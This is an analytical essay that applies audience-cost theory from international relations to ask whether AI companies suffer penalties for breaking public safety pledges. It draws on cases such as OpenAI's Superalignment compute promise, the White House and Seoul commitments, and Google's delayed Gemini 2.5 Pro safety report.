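Suppose leaders in three countries each face 100 crises in which an opponent has defied their threat. Leaving audience costs aside, carrying out the threat would be worse for a leader than backing down by between 0 and 10 units, spread evenly across the crises. Leaders back down whenever this difference is greater than the audience cost.

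| Audience cost | Times the leader backs down | What a historian finds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 80 small penalties |
| 9 | 10 | 10 large penalties |
| 12 | 0 | Nothing |

The average audience cost across the three countries is about 7.7, but the average penalty the historian finds is about 2.8. The third country has the highest audience cost, yet its history contains no evidence of one. Selection also begins earlier than the table shows, because a leader with a lot to lose may never make the threat.

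Snyder and Borghard think this argument goes too far. They reply that audience costs can matter only if leaders run some risk of punishment, and that some leaders do fail to carry out their threats, so researchers can observe what happens to them. The second point is stronger than the first, because a penalty can deter everyone without anyone suffering it. Leaders do misjudge their opponents and run out of money, as Eden did. Even in Fearon's game, states that are reluctant to fight sometimes hold out for a while, then back down and suffer a penalty. Selection can therefore explain why visible penalties are rare, but it can't easily explain why nearly all the leaders who did back down seem to have escaped an inconsistency cost.

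It might be possible to measure the penalties indirectly. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (*American Journal of Political Science*, 2018) reports that Schultz's problem had led some to call audience costs the "dark matter" of political science. The paper builds leaders' foresight into a model of repeated crises and estimates how large each country's audience cost would have to be to explain its behavior. It finds that a free press, the rules for appointing and removing leaders, and historical rivalries all help determine the cost. A country with higher audience costs starts more disputes because it expects to stand firm and its opponent to give way. But higher costs everywhere would produce more peace, because countries would be warier of starting disputes with each other.

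These estimates are useful, but they depend on the model's assumption that leaders foresee the penalty and act on it. If leaders stand firm for some other reason, such as pride, the estimated audience costs may reflect that instead.

### Why the mechanism is hard to find

Gartzke and Lupu doubt the theory too, but they also doubt that its critics have refuted it. Audience costs are a mechanism, and most research methods are better at detecting effects than the mechanisms that produce them. A drug trial, for example, can show that a drug works without showing how. Similarly, even proof that democracies win more crises would not show that audience costs were the reason, because democracies might choose weaker opponents.

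Case studies are meant to trace leaders' reasoning through documents. But a leader who planned to use the public's anger as leverage would have good reason not to write this down, since the public might not cooperate if it found out. Leaders may also sense that going back on their word would hurt them without ever saying so. Gartzke and Lupu therefore think it is a mistake to infer from a lack of documentary evidence that audience costs played no part.

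Gartzke and Lupu are right about the documents, but their argument protects the theory in a way that makes it less useful. If neither outcomes nor archives can count against audience costs, they can't provide much support for them either. Gartzke and Lupu acknowledge that critics can reasonably see the difficulty of testing the theory as a mark against it. They recommend testing its assumptions separately, starting with whether the public knows enough about a crisis to punish anyone.

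### Leaders who don't foresee the penalty

Jayme Schlesinger and Jack Levy argued in 2021 that leaders may be unaware of audience costs and that, to the extent these costs work, leaders may have to learn about them. They studied Britain's part in the Schleswig-Holstein crisis of 1863–64. The prime minister, Lord Palmerston, had hinted in Parliament that anyone who attacked Denmark would have more than Denmark to fight. Prussia and Austria attacked, and Britain stayed out. The House of Lords censured the government, which narrowly survived a vote in the Commons.

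This is awkward for the selection reply, which assumes that leaders foresee the penalty and avoid it. If they don't foresee it, history should contain many punished leaders. A defender of the theory can't easily attribute the lack of punishments to leaders' foresight while attributing their broken threats to a lack of it. Learning partly resolves this problem, since a few early leaders may be punished and later ones may learn from their example.

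AI companies have been making safety pledges for only a few years, so their executives have had few chances to see what happens to a company that breaks one. The first companies to break important pledges may misjudge the penalty. Their competitors will learn more from what happens to them than from a tenth or twentieth case.

### What to look for in a company's conduct

If a company keeps its pledges and nobody punishes it, its record alone doesn't show whether the audience cost is zero or very large, because the company may have kept them for other reasons.

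The penalty a company faces for breaking its pledges is easier to infer if it breaks them often and openly. In the table of three countries, leaders with an audience cost of 9 back down in one crisis in ten, and those with an audience cost of 2 back down in eight in ten. Someone who saw a leader back down in eight of ten crises could rule out an audience cost of 9. Similarly, a company that repeatedly and openly breaks clear pledges either faces a small penalty or has a great deal to gain. Selection can't then explain why nobody has seen a large penalty, because the company's audience has had many chances to impose one. Secret breaches don't support this inference, since the audience has had no chance to object.

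Three tests from the historical dispute help in judging a particular case.

1. Was the commitment clear? If a company never said exactly what it would do, the lack of a penalty shows only that it left itself a way out. Vague wording is as common in AI pledges as in military threats.

2. Was the audience already in favor of the policy? Employees who wanted the company to withhold a model will be angry if it releases the model, as Americans who wanted a tougher line on Iran were angry with Carter. Their anger doesn't show that they mind the broken pledge. Nor does the contentment of customers who wanted the model show that broken pledges are free, since they may mind a little and like the model more. The most telling audience would be one that welcomed the release and still punished the company for breaking its word.

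3. Did the leader act as if a penalty were expected? Kennedy regretted his warning, and McNamara looked for a cheap way to honor it. A company might similarly delay a release, rewrite a pledge before breaking it, or prepare a long justification. What it gives up to avoid an open breach is a rough guide to the penalty it expects. Rewriting a pledge costs almost nothing, so a company might do it to avoid even slight embarrassment. If it instead gives up three months' revenue from a model, and has no other reason to wait, it must expect breaking the pledge to cost at least that much.

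## Who can punish an AI company or its chief executive

A company that gives up months of revenue rather than openly break a pledge must fear that someone would punish it. In Fearon's model, leaders fear voters, but nobody elects the head of an AI company. Directors, staff, customers, investors and governments might punish the company instead. Some of these groups can harm it badly, but several may prefer that it break its pledge.

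### Leaders without voters

Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argued that most dictators depend on insiders who can remove them, and that these insiders can punish a leader for backing down, as voters can, under three conditions. The insiders must be able and willing to act together, they must think it worse to back down from a threat than never to have made one, and foreign governments must be able to see that the leader could be removed. Political scientists used to assume that democracies had higher audience costs, since a dictator has no election to lose.

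For officials who want to punish a dictator, the hard part is acting together. Weeks compares it to a stag hunt, in which hunters catch a stag only if enough of them join in, and anyone who doubts the others does better to catch rabbits alone. An official who moves against a dictator alone may go to prison, so each waits for the others. A dictator can stop officials from plotting by controlling the secret police, and can make them unwilling to plot by filling high offices with relatives and protégés, who would lose their positions if he fell. Khrushchev had neither protection. In 1964 his colleagues secured the support of the KGB, the Soviet secret police, before they removed him, and nearly all of them kept their posts.

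Weeks then used military disputes from 1946 to 1999 to estimate how likely a country was to meet armed resistance when it threatened or used force against another.

| Type of government making the threat | Who can remove the leader | Estimated chance of resistance |
|---|---|---|
| Stable democracy | Voters | about 27% |
| Single-party state | Party officials | about 27% |
| Military regime | Fellow officers | about 37% |
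| New democracy | Voters, under untested rules | 44% |
| Personalist dictatorship | Almost nobody | 48% |

Single-party states did as well as democracies, which fits the argument. But the estimates are imprecise, and of the other four types in the table, only personalist dictatorships clearly differed from democracies. The data also include many incidents without an explicit threat, so Downes and Sechser's objection to earlier research applies here too. Weeks's three conditions are more useful than the percentages for thinking about companies.

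### What the audience can find out

Insiders can usually see for themselves when a leader has backed down, so in Weeks's account a free press isn't necessary. The third condition is also fairly easy to meet in a stable country, because foreign governments only need to know that insiders could punish the leader, not what those insiders think of the policy. Information is a much bigger problem for customers and the general public, who depend on what they hear.

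In *Politicians, the Media, and Domestic Audience Costs*, Slantchev (2006) argues that rational citizens punish a leader for backing down only when they learn something bad about the leader, such as that the leader chose a policy they would have rejected if they had known the same facts. They forgive honest mistakes, but they need information to tell a mistake from misconduct, and both the government and the opposition have reasons to distort it. In Slantchev's model, citizens of a democracy who hear only from these two sides can't learn enough to make punishment a credible threat. An independent press can solve the problem even if its reports are sometimes wrong or biased, as long as politicians can't easily manipulate it.

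An AI company and its competitors are like a government and its opposition. The company will call its own release responsible, and a competitor has an interest in calling it reckless. The closest equivalent to an independent press would be an outside evaluator who can test the model and is free to publish the results.

The need for access can compromise such an evaluator, however. Potter and Baum describe how reporters who depend on officials for news often repeat the officials' version of events. An evaluator who needs a company's permission to test its next model is under similar pressure. Potter and Baum conclude that democratic leaders must tie their hands twice, first by allowing an independent press to develop and then by making the public commitment. A company that wants people to believe its pledges would also have to start by giving access to people who could embarrass it.

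Slantchev also found that an audience can hold a leader to a commitment only if it cares more than the leader does about the consequences of backing down. Otherwise the leader would keep the commitment without any pressure. Shareholders, for example, will not punish a chief executive for releasing a dangerous model if they worry about such models less than the executive does.

### Chief executives and their boards

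A chief executive's position depends on who controls the board. In a company with widely held shares, the directors can dismiss the chief executive and keep their own seats, much as Khrushchev's colleagues did. A founder who holds most of the shareholder votes is more like a personalist dictator, because he or she can replace any director who objects.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, controls a majority of the company's votes through shares that carry ten votes each. At Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold roughly half the votes in the same way. They are an audience that could probably remove the chief executive, Sundar Pichai. At Anthropic, a trust whose members own no shares in the company can choose a majority of the directors, but a large enough majority of shareholders can change that arrangement without the trustees' consent.

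OpenAI in 2023 was more like one of Weeks's new democracies, because its rules gave the directors power over the chief executive but nobody had tested those rules. A nonprofit board controlled the company, and its outside directors held no shares. On November 17, four of the six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's biggest investor, unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within a week, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

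Altman's dismissal was probably not an audience cost, because the directors objected to how he had dealt with them, not to a broken public promise. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal concluded in March 2024 that it had not arisen from concerns about safety or the pace of development.

The OpenAI board's firing of Sam Altman in November 2023 is still the clearest test of whether insiders can remove the head of a leading AI company. Four directors acted together to remove him, but the staff then acted together to bring him back. Employees could see from the letter threatening to quit how many others were ready to leave, and Microsoft had offered them jobs, so leaving together carried little risk. Like a dictator's protégés, many employees also stood to lose if their leader fell, because they expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis had put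 that deal in doubt.

OpenAI's nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors when the company reorganized in October 2025. But the events of November 2023 could deter a board from dismissing a popular chief executive over a broken pledge. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman that month, nearly all the staff threatened to quit, and he returned within days while three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. The threat of dismissal would be more credible if the staff cared about the pledge.

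### Staff

Some AI safety researchers have publicly quit their companies. In May 2024, Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling much more capable AI, resigned and said publicly that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported that several safety researchers publicly left OpenAI and Anthropic within about a week in February 2026.

Skilled researchers are hard to replace and may join a competitor, so a company has good reason to fear losing many at once. A few departures are less threatening, and they leave behind a staff that cares less about safety, which makes the next pledge easier to break. Researchers will also lose some of their power if AI systems take over more of their work.

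Employees who leave can still inform outsiders if they are free to talk. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after journalists revealed it. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking AI companies not to punish people who raise concerns about risk. They said ordinary whistleblower protections cover illegal activity, but many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. Someone who reported a broken voluntary pledge would have had the same problem.

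Resignations are weak evidence of an audience cost, because researchers who care about safety might have left even if the company had promised nothing.

### Customers

Customers react to hypocrisy, at least when researchers show it to them. In six studies, *Hypocrites! Social Media Reactions and Stakeholder Backlash to Conflicting CSR Information* found that people saw a company as hypocritical when news reports contradicted its claims about its social responsibility. Some reports were that the company's results didn't match its claims, and others were that it had ulterior motives.

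Timing also affects how consumers react to a company's conduct. *The Joint Effect of Corporate Social Irresponsibility and Social Responsibility*, from the Institute for Public Relations, describes two experiments by Cen April Yue and colleagues, with 361 and 291 American consumers. Participants reacted worse to a company that behaved well and badly at the same time than to one that behaved badly first and well afterwards. An AI company that promises caution while rushing development may therefore annoy people more than one that makes the promise after a scandal.

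Some evidence suggests that customers also buy less. *Corporate Social Hypocrisy and Firm Sales* (2019) combined two experiments with ten years of data on 3,308 firms, and found that consumers bought less from companies that falsely claimed to be responsible. But the effect of bad conduct in general seems to be small. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *On Corporate Social Issues* (2023), Hans Bonde Christensen and colleagues report no consistent change in weekly sales at about 50,000 American shops after news of 2,439 severe incidents of corporate misconduct. Sales of the company's brands fell only after the 76 incidents with the most negative and extensive coverage, when they dropped by 5.8% for four weeks.

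If sales then recovered completely, a brand would have lost

$$5.8\% \times \frac{4}{52} \approx 0.4\%$$

of a year's sales. That was the customers' whole reaction to the misconduct, so any part due to a broken promise must usually have been smaller still. The 76 incidents were also only about 3% of the total. A broken AI pledge would need to be a major news story before most customers reacted at all.

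Switching chatbots is much easier than switching political parties or banks, and many people did it in early 2026. According to Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* (2026), Anthropic lost a US Defense Department contract after refusing to let the department use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous lethal weapons. The contract was worth up to $200 million, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Hours after Anthropic lost it, OpenAI announced its own deal with the department.

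Tech Newsday's *QuitGPT* (2026) cites figures from the research firm Sensor Tower showing that on February 28, Americans uninstalled the ChatGPT app about four times as often as the day before, while downloads of Claude rose by 51%. Anthropic had given up revenue to keep a restriction, and customers rewarded it. A company that publicly keeps a costly safety pledge might hope for the same.

But OpenAI had not been caught breaking a pledge, so the boycott doesn't measure an audience cost. Users seem to have objected to the deal itself, even though Axios reported that the department had agreed to limits similar to Anthropic's.

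The damage to OpenAI is also hard to find in later figures. ChatGPT's share of AI assistant users was 46.4% at the end of May, according to Sensor Tower data reported in 凤凰网's *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (2026). It had been above 50% until January, so the decline probably began before the boycott. Google's Gemini, which had no part in the dispute, had 27.7% of users and Claude had 10.3%. ChatGPT still had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. In September, people used it more than ever, with an estimated 61 billion sessions, according to EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026). ChatGPT's use kept growing despite the boycott, though it might have grown faster without it.

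### Investors

Investors can punish a company by selling its shares, voting against its directors or refusing it more money. The closest thing to a measured audience cost for companies comes from the stock market. Connelly and Trudell, in *Hypocrisy penalty*, describe a study of the companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. They used software to score how much each company wrote about its own virtue in letters to shareholders, then looked at its share price the day after news of unethical behavior. Prices fell by 1.5% at companies that had talked a lot about virtue and by 0.4% at the others. The difference is

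$$1.5 - 0.4 = 1.1 \text{ percentage points}$$

or more than half a billion dollars for an average company in the index.

This comparison is similar to the one that defines an audience cost, but the companies chose how much to talk about virtue, and those that talked most may have differed in other ways. General talk of integrity is also much vaguer than a pledge. The study's most relevant finding for AI companies is that the extra penalty disappeared where investors expected a company to do well in the future. A leading AI company that released a very profitable model in breach of a pledge might well avoid the extra penalty too.

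The effect of misconduct on a company's share price can also depend on who was harmed. *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets* (Armour, Mayer and Polo, 2011) examined how share prices responded when British regulators fined financial firms. On average, firms lost almost nine times as much value through reputational damage as they paid in fines, but only when the misconduct had harmed customers or investors. When it had harmed third parties, share prices if anything rose slightly. In a VoxEU column, the researchers concluded that fines for harming third parties should be much larger.

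Many AI safety pledges concern harm to third parties. If a released model helps someone build a biological weapon, most of the victims will not be the company's customers. The market is therefore likely to impose the weakest penalties on the breaches that could do the most harm, unless investors expect lawsuits or new laws.

### Emissions targets that companies missed

The best evidence on what happens when companies miss public targets comes from climate policy. In a 2025 study in *Nature Climate Change*, Shirley Lu of Harvard Business School and two colleagues followed 1,041 companies that had promised to cut their emissions by 2020. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives most of the counts.

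| What happened to the target | Companies | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The company reported meeting it | 633 | 61% |
| The company reported missing it | 88 | 8% |
| The target disappeared | 320 | 31% |

A target "disappeared" if the company stopped reporting on it or moved it to a later date. Finnair, for example, promised in 2017 to cut the carbon intensity of its business by about 17% by 2020. In 2020, its financial statements omitted that target and included two new ones, for 2025 and 2045.

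The researchers checked 117 of the 320 companies whose targets had disappeared and found that 63% would have missed them. If the same was true of all 320, about 200 companies missed their targets in addition to the 88 that said they had.

The researchers searched two news databases and found coverage of only three of the 88 admitted failures. Trellis' *The consequences of missing emissions targets?* reports that, on average, the companies that admitted failure saw no change in their share prices, media coverage, environmental ratings or number of shareholder resolutions. Yet companies had gained better coverage and higher ratings when they announced their targets. As in the earlier example where every company makes a pledge, the goodwill from pledging is worth more than the penalty for breaking the pledge.

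Companies may go unpunished for breaking a promise because people haven't heard about it, rather than because nobody minds. The researchers read 78 reports from companies that had missed their targets. Only 26 acknowledged the failure, and only 16 of those used plain words such as "missed". FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear were open about missing their targets, and all three got bad press. After headlines reported the failures at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, both companies' shares fell relative to the market, and shareholders later proposed environmental resolutions.

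Three companies are too few to prove much, but they suggest that the penalty falls on those that admit a breach. An AI company that sees this has a reason to rewrite a pledge quietly, or to replace it with a more ambitious promise for a later date. AI companies get far more press attention than most of the firms in the study, so they may find it harder to drop a famous pledge unnoticed than an obscure one, such as a promise in an appendix about how often to test a model.

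Most of the companies still met their targets, although there seemed to be no penalty for missing them. Many targets may have been easy. According to CarbonCopy's *About 40% firms fail or disappear after announcing emissions reduction targets*, the companies least likely to meet theirs were in energy and materials, where cutting emissions tends to be expensive. A good overall record on pledges may similarly hide a poor record on those that are expensive to keep.

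Investors may even prefer a broken promise. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Corporate Emissions Target Announcements*, examined 2,417 announcements of new emissions targets and found that share prices fell by an average of 0.235% over five days. Prices fell further when the company had reported its emissions for longer or had an outside firm check them. Companies whose shares fell more also later cut their emissions more. Investors seem to have recognized which promises were serious and expected those to be expensive. If so, they had no reason to be angry when a company gave one up.

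Jiang and colleagues also caution that the earlier study tested the share prices of only 90 companies, so it could easily have missed a small effect. A fall of 0.2%, for example, would be hard to detect in so few companies but also too small to stop an AI company from releasing a valuable model.

### Governments

Governments can cancel contracts, write new rules and impose fines, but they don't always use these powers to make companies more cautious. In the Pentagon dispute, the US government punished Anthropic for insisting on limits.

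Some states have begun to turn published safety frameworks into legal duties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that develop the most powerful models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each must publish a safety framework and follow it, and must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish frameworks and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

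A company fined for skipping a test it promised in its framework owes the money under a statute, even if everyone forgives it, so the fine isn't evidence that public opinion can hold companies to their word. The fine resembles an audience cost because a company that never promised the test can't be fined for skipping it.

Legal penalties and disapproval also apply to different kinds of breach. Under SB 53, a company can change its framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company that secretly ignores its framework breaks the law, but one that openly weakens the framework first does not, and can be punished only by disapproval.

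The fines are small, too. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $500 million. Even if the damage to its reputation cost nine times the fine, as in the British cases, the total would be 2%.

The laws may do more by informing other audiences, which can increase audience costs even though a legal duty is not itself an audience cost. SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents to the state and protects employees who report serious dangers. A court case over a false statement would also give journalists a reliable account of a breach.

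### Costs to the company and costs to its leader

A penalty that would hurt the company may hardly affect the person who decides whether to break the pledge. In Fearon's model, the leader makes the commitment, decides whether to keep it and suffers for breaking it. In a company, shareholders bear most of the loss from a boycott or a fine, while a chief executive may keep the job and still get credit for a successful AI model.

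Suppose that breaking a pledge would gain a company $10 billion and incur an audience cost of $2 billion, and that its chief executive owns 1% of the shares. The chief executive would gain $80 million. A larger shareholding wouldn't change the decision, because it would increase the gain and the loss in proportion. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the board would dismiss the chief executive for breaking the pledge, and that the chief executive would give up $1 billion to avoid dismissal. The expected loss of $100 million exceeds the $80 million gain, so the chief executive keeps the pledge, even though the company would have profited from breaking it.

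Personal penalties, such as lost pay, can therefore work where much larger corporate ones don't. Jiang and colleagues found that among companies whose shares fell when they announced emissions targets, only those that linked executives' pay to environmental and social goals later made significant cuts in emissions intensity. An AI company could link its chief executive's bonus to safety tests, though this would have little effect on a founder with billions of dollars in shares. Losing the bonus would also be a contractual penalty rather than an audience cost, unless the board based the bonus on how people reacted.

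Money may not matter most to these leaders. Altman told a Senate committee in 2023 that he owned no shares in OpenAI. A leader in that position has little to fear from investors who sell, but may care a great deal about staying in charge or what other researchers think.

Dismissing a leader can also help the company. Weeks points out that a country may regain credibility by replacing a leader who bluffed, which gives insiders a reason to do it. A board could similarly blame a broken pledge on a departed chief executive and ask people to trust the next one. This works badly if the company's value depends on its leader, as OpenAI's staff and investors seem to have believed in 2023.

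### How much trust companies have to lose

People who never expected a company to keep its word may not be very disappointed when it doesn't. In a Pew Research Center survey published in April 2025, 59% of American adults had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. Gallup and Bentley University found in 2025 that 31% of Americans trusted businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly, up from 21% in 2023.

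Neither survey asked whether people expected AI companies to keep specific promises. Someone might think a company is generally irresponsible but still expect it to honor a clear commitment to withhold a model. Even so, the results suggest that many people would not find a broken pledge surprising.

If disapproval depends on surprise, low trust makes audience costs much smaller. Suppose breaking a pledge would lower a company's approval by 15 points among people who were certain the company would keep it, and by proportionately less among people who had doubts. If the public on average gave the pledge a 30% chance of being kept, approval would fall by 4.5 points. Low trust also reduces the goodwill a company gains by making a pledge, so it discourages insincere pledges as well as making them less damaging to break.

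People can be angry about something they fully expected. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does Corporate Silence Backfire* describes research on companies that stayed silent when the public might have wanted them to speak out. A moderate rise in the public's expectation that a company would speak, based on its past behavior, was associated with about 5% more criticism when it didn't. The belief that the company had a responsibility to speak was associated with a larger increase, 19%.

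A cynical public could therefore still punish a company for breaking an AI safety pledge if it believed the company had a duty to keep it. A company that has built its reputation on safety would probably have more to lose, because people expect more of it and have heard it accept the responsibility. Its staff are likely to expect the most, since many joined because of its promises.

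## Pledges made at summits, in testimony and in announcements

Within ten weeks in 2023, OpenAI made safety statements to a legislature, the public and the White House. In May, its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate subcommittee that the government should license powerful AI. In early July, the company announced that it would devote a fifth of its computing power to controlling future AI systems. Later that month, it was among the first seven companies to sign the White House commitments.

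A company can make its own announcements as exact as it likes, and its staff can often see whether it follows through. Summit pledges tend to be vaguer because the text has to suit every company that signs. The ministers and journalists who hear them can't see inside the companies and soon move on to other work. Legislators who hear testimony can make a voluntary promise compulsory, which employees and customers can't do. But witnesses mostly give them opinions and descriptions rather than promises, and different legislators may be in charge two years later.

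### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the company promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem. OpenAI also used the post to recruit, urging successful machine-learning researchers to switch to safety work.

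The team lasted ten months. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the rest of the roughly 25-person team to other work. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI reset its computing budgets every quarter, and senior managers routinely turned down the team's requests for extra chips in between. The company did not respond to Kahn, although a single figure for the team's share would have answered the charge.

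OpenAI's pledge was hard to check even though it included a number. One of Kahn's sources said the team never learned how the company would count the 20%. Suppose OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of computing power by July 2023. It would owe 200 units in the first year if the pledge meant 20% in each of the four years, but 50 if it meant 5% a year. If OpenAI could give 1% a year at first and most of the rest in the fourth year, it would owe only 10 units in the first year, and nobody could prove a breach before July 2027.

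OpenAI very probably broke the pledge. It disbanded the team that was supposed to do much of the work, and Leike, then head of alignment, who should have known about any large allocation elsewhere, wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI could also have counted other teams' work, because it had promised the computing power for work on the problem rather than to the team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute.

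The visible damage was the loss of staff. Kahn counted at least six other safety researchers who had left in the preceding months, and Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024) reported that August that nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of human-level AI had gone. Only some of this can be an audience cost, because researchers who can't get chips are unhappy whether or not anyone promised them any. Sutskever had voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023 and never returned to work after Altman came back. Daniel Kokotajlo, another researcher who left, made the much wider complaint that he had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle very capable AI responsibly.

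Few reporters would write about a company that gave a small research team too few chips, but OpenAI's unmet promise of 20% made the shortage newsworthy. OpenAI would have avoided the embarrassment by promising nothing, so the embarrassment counts as an audience cost, though probably a small one.

Investors don't seem to have minded that OpenAI broke its word. The November 2023 crisis put in doubt a share sale that valued the company at about $86 billion. By 2026 it was worth $852 billion, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. It might have been worth slightly more if it had kept its word, but nobody could detect such a small difference when the company was growing that fast.

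Elon Musk, who had funded OpenAI in its early years and now runs a competitor, sued over a broader promise. He thought the company had betrayed its founding purpose as a nonprofit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) described the central fight as being over whether either man could be trusted to put safety ahead of money and control. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed the claims. Musk had far more money and motive than most people who object to a broken promise, but he still could not get the court to penalize OpenAI.

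### Scoring the White House commitments

The White House commitments were broader and vaguer. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models with outside help, to publish reports on what the models could and couldn't do, and to protect model weights, the files a thief would need to run a model. The Biden administration created no system for checking whether the companies kept these promises.

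*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* is the most detailed attempt to check. Four researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and asked them about each of the 16 companies. They answered yes only if they found evidence in something the company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 52%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, and Apple lowest, with 13%. On protecting model weights, the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

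A longer version of *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* also gives 22.9% as the average for protecting model weights, which can't be right. Eleven of the 16 companies got no points on the three questions about this, and none of the other five got all three points, so the average could be at most 10 points out of 48, or 20.8%. The lower figure fits the individual scores.

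A score of zero doesn't show that a company broke its promise. Apart from the commitment to public reporting, the companies hadn't promised to publish evidence, and a company with good security has reasons not to describe it. Nvidia, for example, may guard its weights closely and still have scored zero.

Some scores are too high. Half of the companies made no models that generate audio or images, yet they received full marks for the commitment to label such material. Palantir, a data analysis company, scored 11 points out of 30, four of them for labelling. The researchers also gave credit for any constructive step, even if a company's other conduct contradicted it. OpenAI got its point for advancing safety research although it had disbanded its Superalignment team that year.

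The scoring also gives a rare measure of how vague the promises were. Two researchers first scored every company separately and disagreed on 117 of the 480 answers, about a quarter. Two people answering at random would disagree on about half. Some of the disagreement came from incomplete documentation, but the researchers named ambiguous wording as a main source, such as a commitment to "empower" trust and safety teams. If two specialists with a rubric can't agree on whether a company did this, voters and customers are unlikely to agree that it broke its promise.

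The high scores also do not show that the promises changed anything. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but companies also do this to sell their models. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%. The researchers suspect that the early signatories' normal practices were already closer to what the White House wanted.

OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies to show that they had kept their pledge to share non-public information with the government. They signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. This went beyond advertising because it exposed them to findings they couldn't control. But both companies also wanted the government's trust for other reasons, so they might have signed even if they had never made the pledge.

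By the time the scores appeared in 2025, voters had replaced the administration that brokered the commitments. That administration had said it would keep reminding companies of their responsibilities. Its successor left the voluntary commitments in place but had little interest in enforcing them, and Apple does not appear to have faced any consequences for scoring 13%. In Fearon's theory, leaders worry that voters will replace them for breaking a promise. Here the audience for the companies' promises was the administration, which had left office before it could respond to the scores.

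### The Seoul deadline

Four large developers agreed at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023 to let governments test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* cites a Politico report that three of them had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute this access by late April 2024. Governments asked companies for new promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. When Computer Weekly asked the British government whether voluntary commitments were enough, the government replied that the Seoul agreements "speak for themselves".

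The Seoul text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), is stronger in places than the White House one. The companies agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and, in the extreme case, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Under the commitments, it should also be possible to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its safeguards are adequate. The phrase "as appropriate" appears four times in eight paragraphs, including in the passages on outside evaluators and the role of governments.

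One promise in the text, that each company would publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025, was easy to check. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published their first frameworks within about a week of the summit's opening. The deadline seems to have had some effect, since the three dates would probably have been further apart if the companies had been planning to publish anyway. They may simply have wanted good publicity at the summit, but even then the promise would have made silence there look bad.

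Like the easier emissions targets, this promise took little effort to keep. A company could meet the deadline by publishing a document whose contents it controlled, without delaying any models.

xAI, Musk's AI company, missed even this deadline. It published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to unspecified future models, and said a revised version would follow within three months. In May, a watchdog group called the Midas Project pointed out that the three months had passed. xAI published its final framework in August, about six months after the summit. In the meantime, it released its most capable model, Grok 4, without a safety report, as TIME noted.

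xAI suffered no obvious penalty. In July 2025, between the missed date and the final framework, the US Defense Department awarded it a contract worth up to $200 million, as it also did Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. A government that wanted companies to honor the Seoul commitments could have made a published framework a condition of the contract. The xAI case therefore supports a modest conclusion: a clear deadline made the breach easy to see, but the audience with the most power either didn't look or didn't care.

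### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google had promised several times to report on its models' safety. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, traced the promise from the White House commitments through a voluntary code that the G7 countries drew up in October 2023 to the Seoul text. Under the White House commitments, reports "should include the safety evaluations conducted". None of the three documents set a deadline for publishing a report.

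On March 25, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no safety report with the model. The dates below come mainly from *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a background paper by PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI.

| Date in 2025 | What Google did |
|---|---|
| March 25 | Released the model as "experimental", with no safety report |
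| April 2–3 | Told reporters that a report was coming and that experimental releases didn't need one yet |
| April 16 | Published a short report that didn't mention outside testers |
| April 28 | Added details of its tests and mentioned outside testers without naming them |
| August 29 | Named some outside testers and said Britain's AI Security Institute had received the model after its release |

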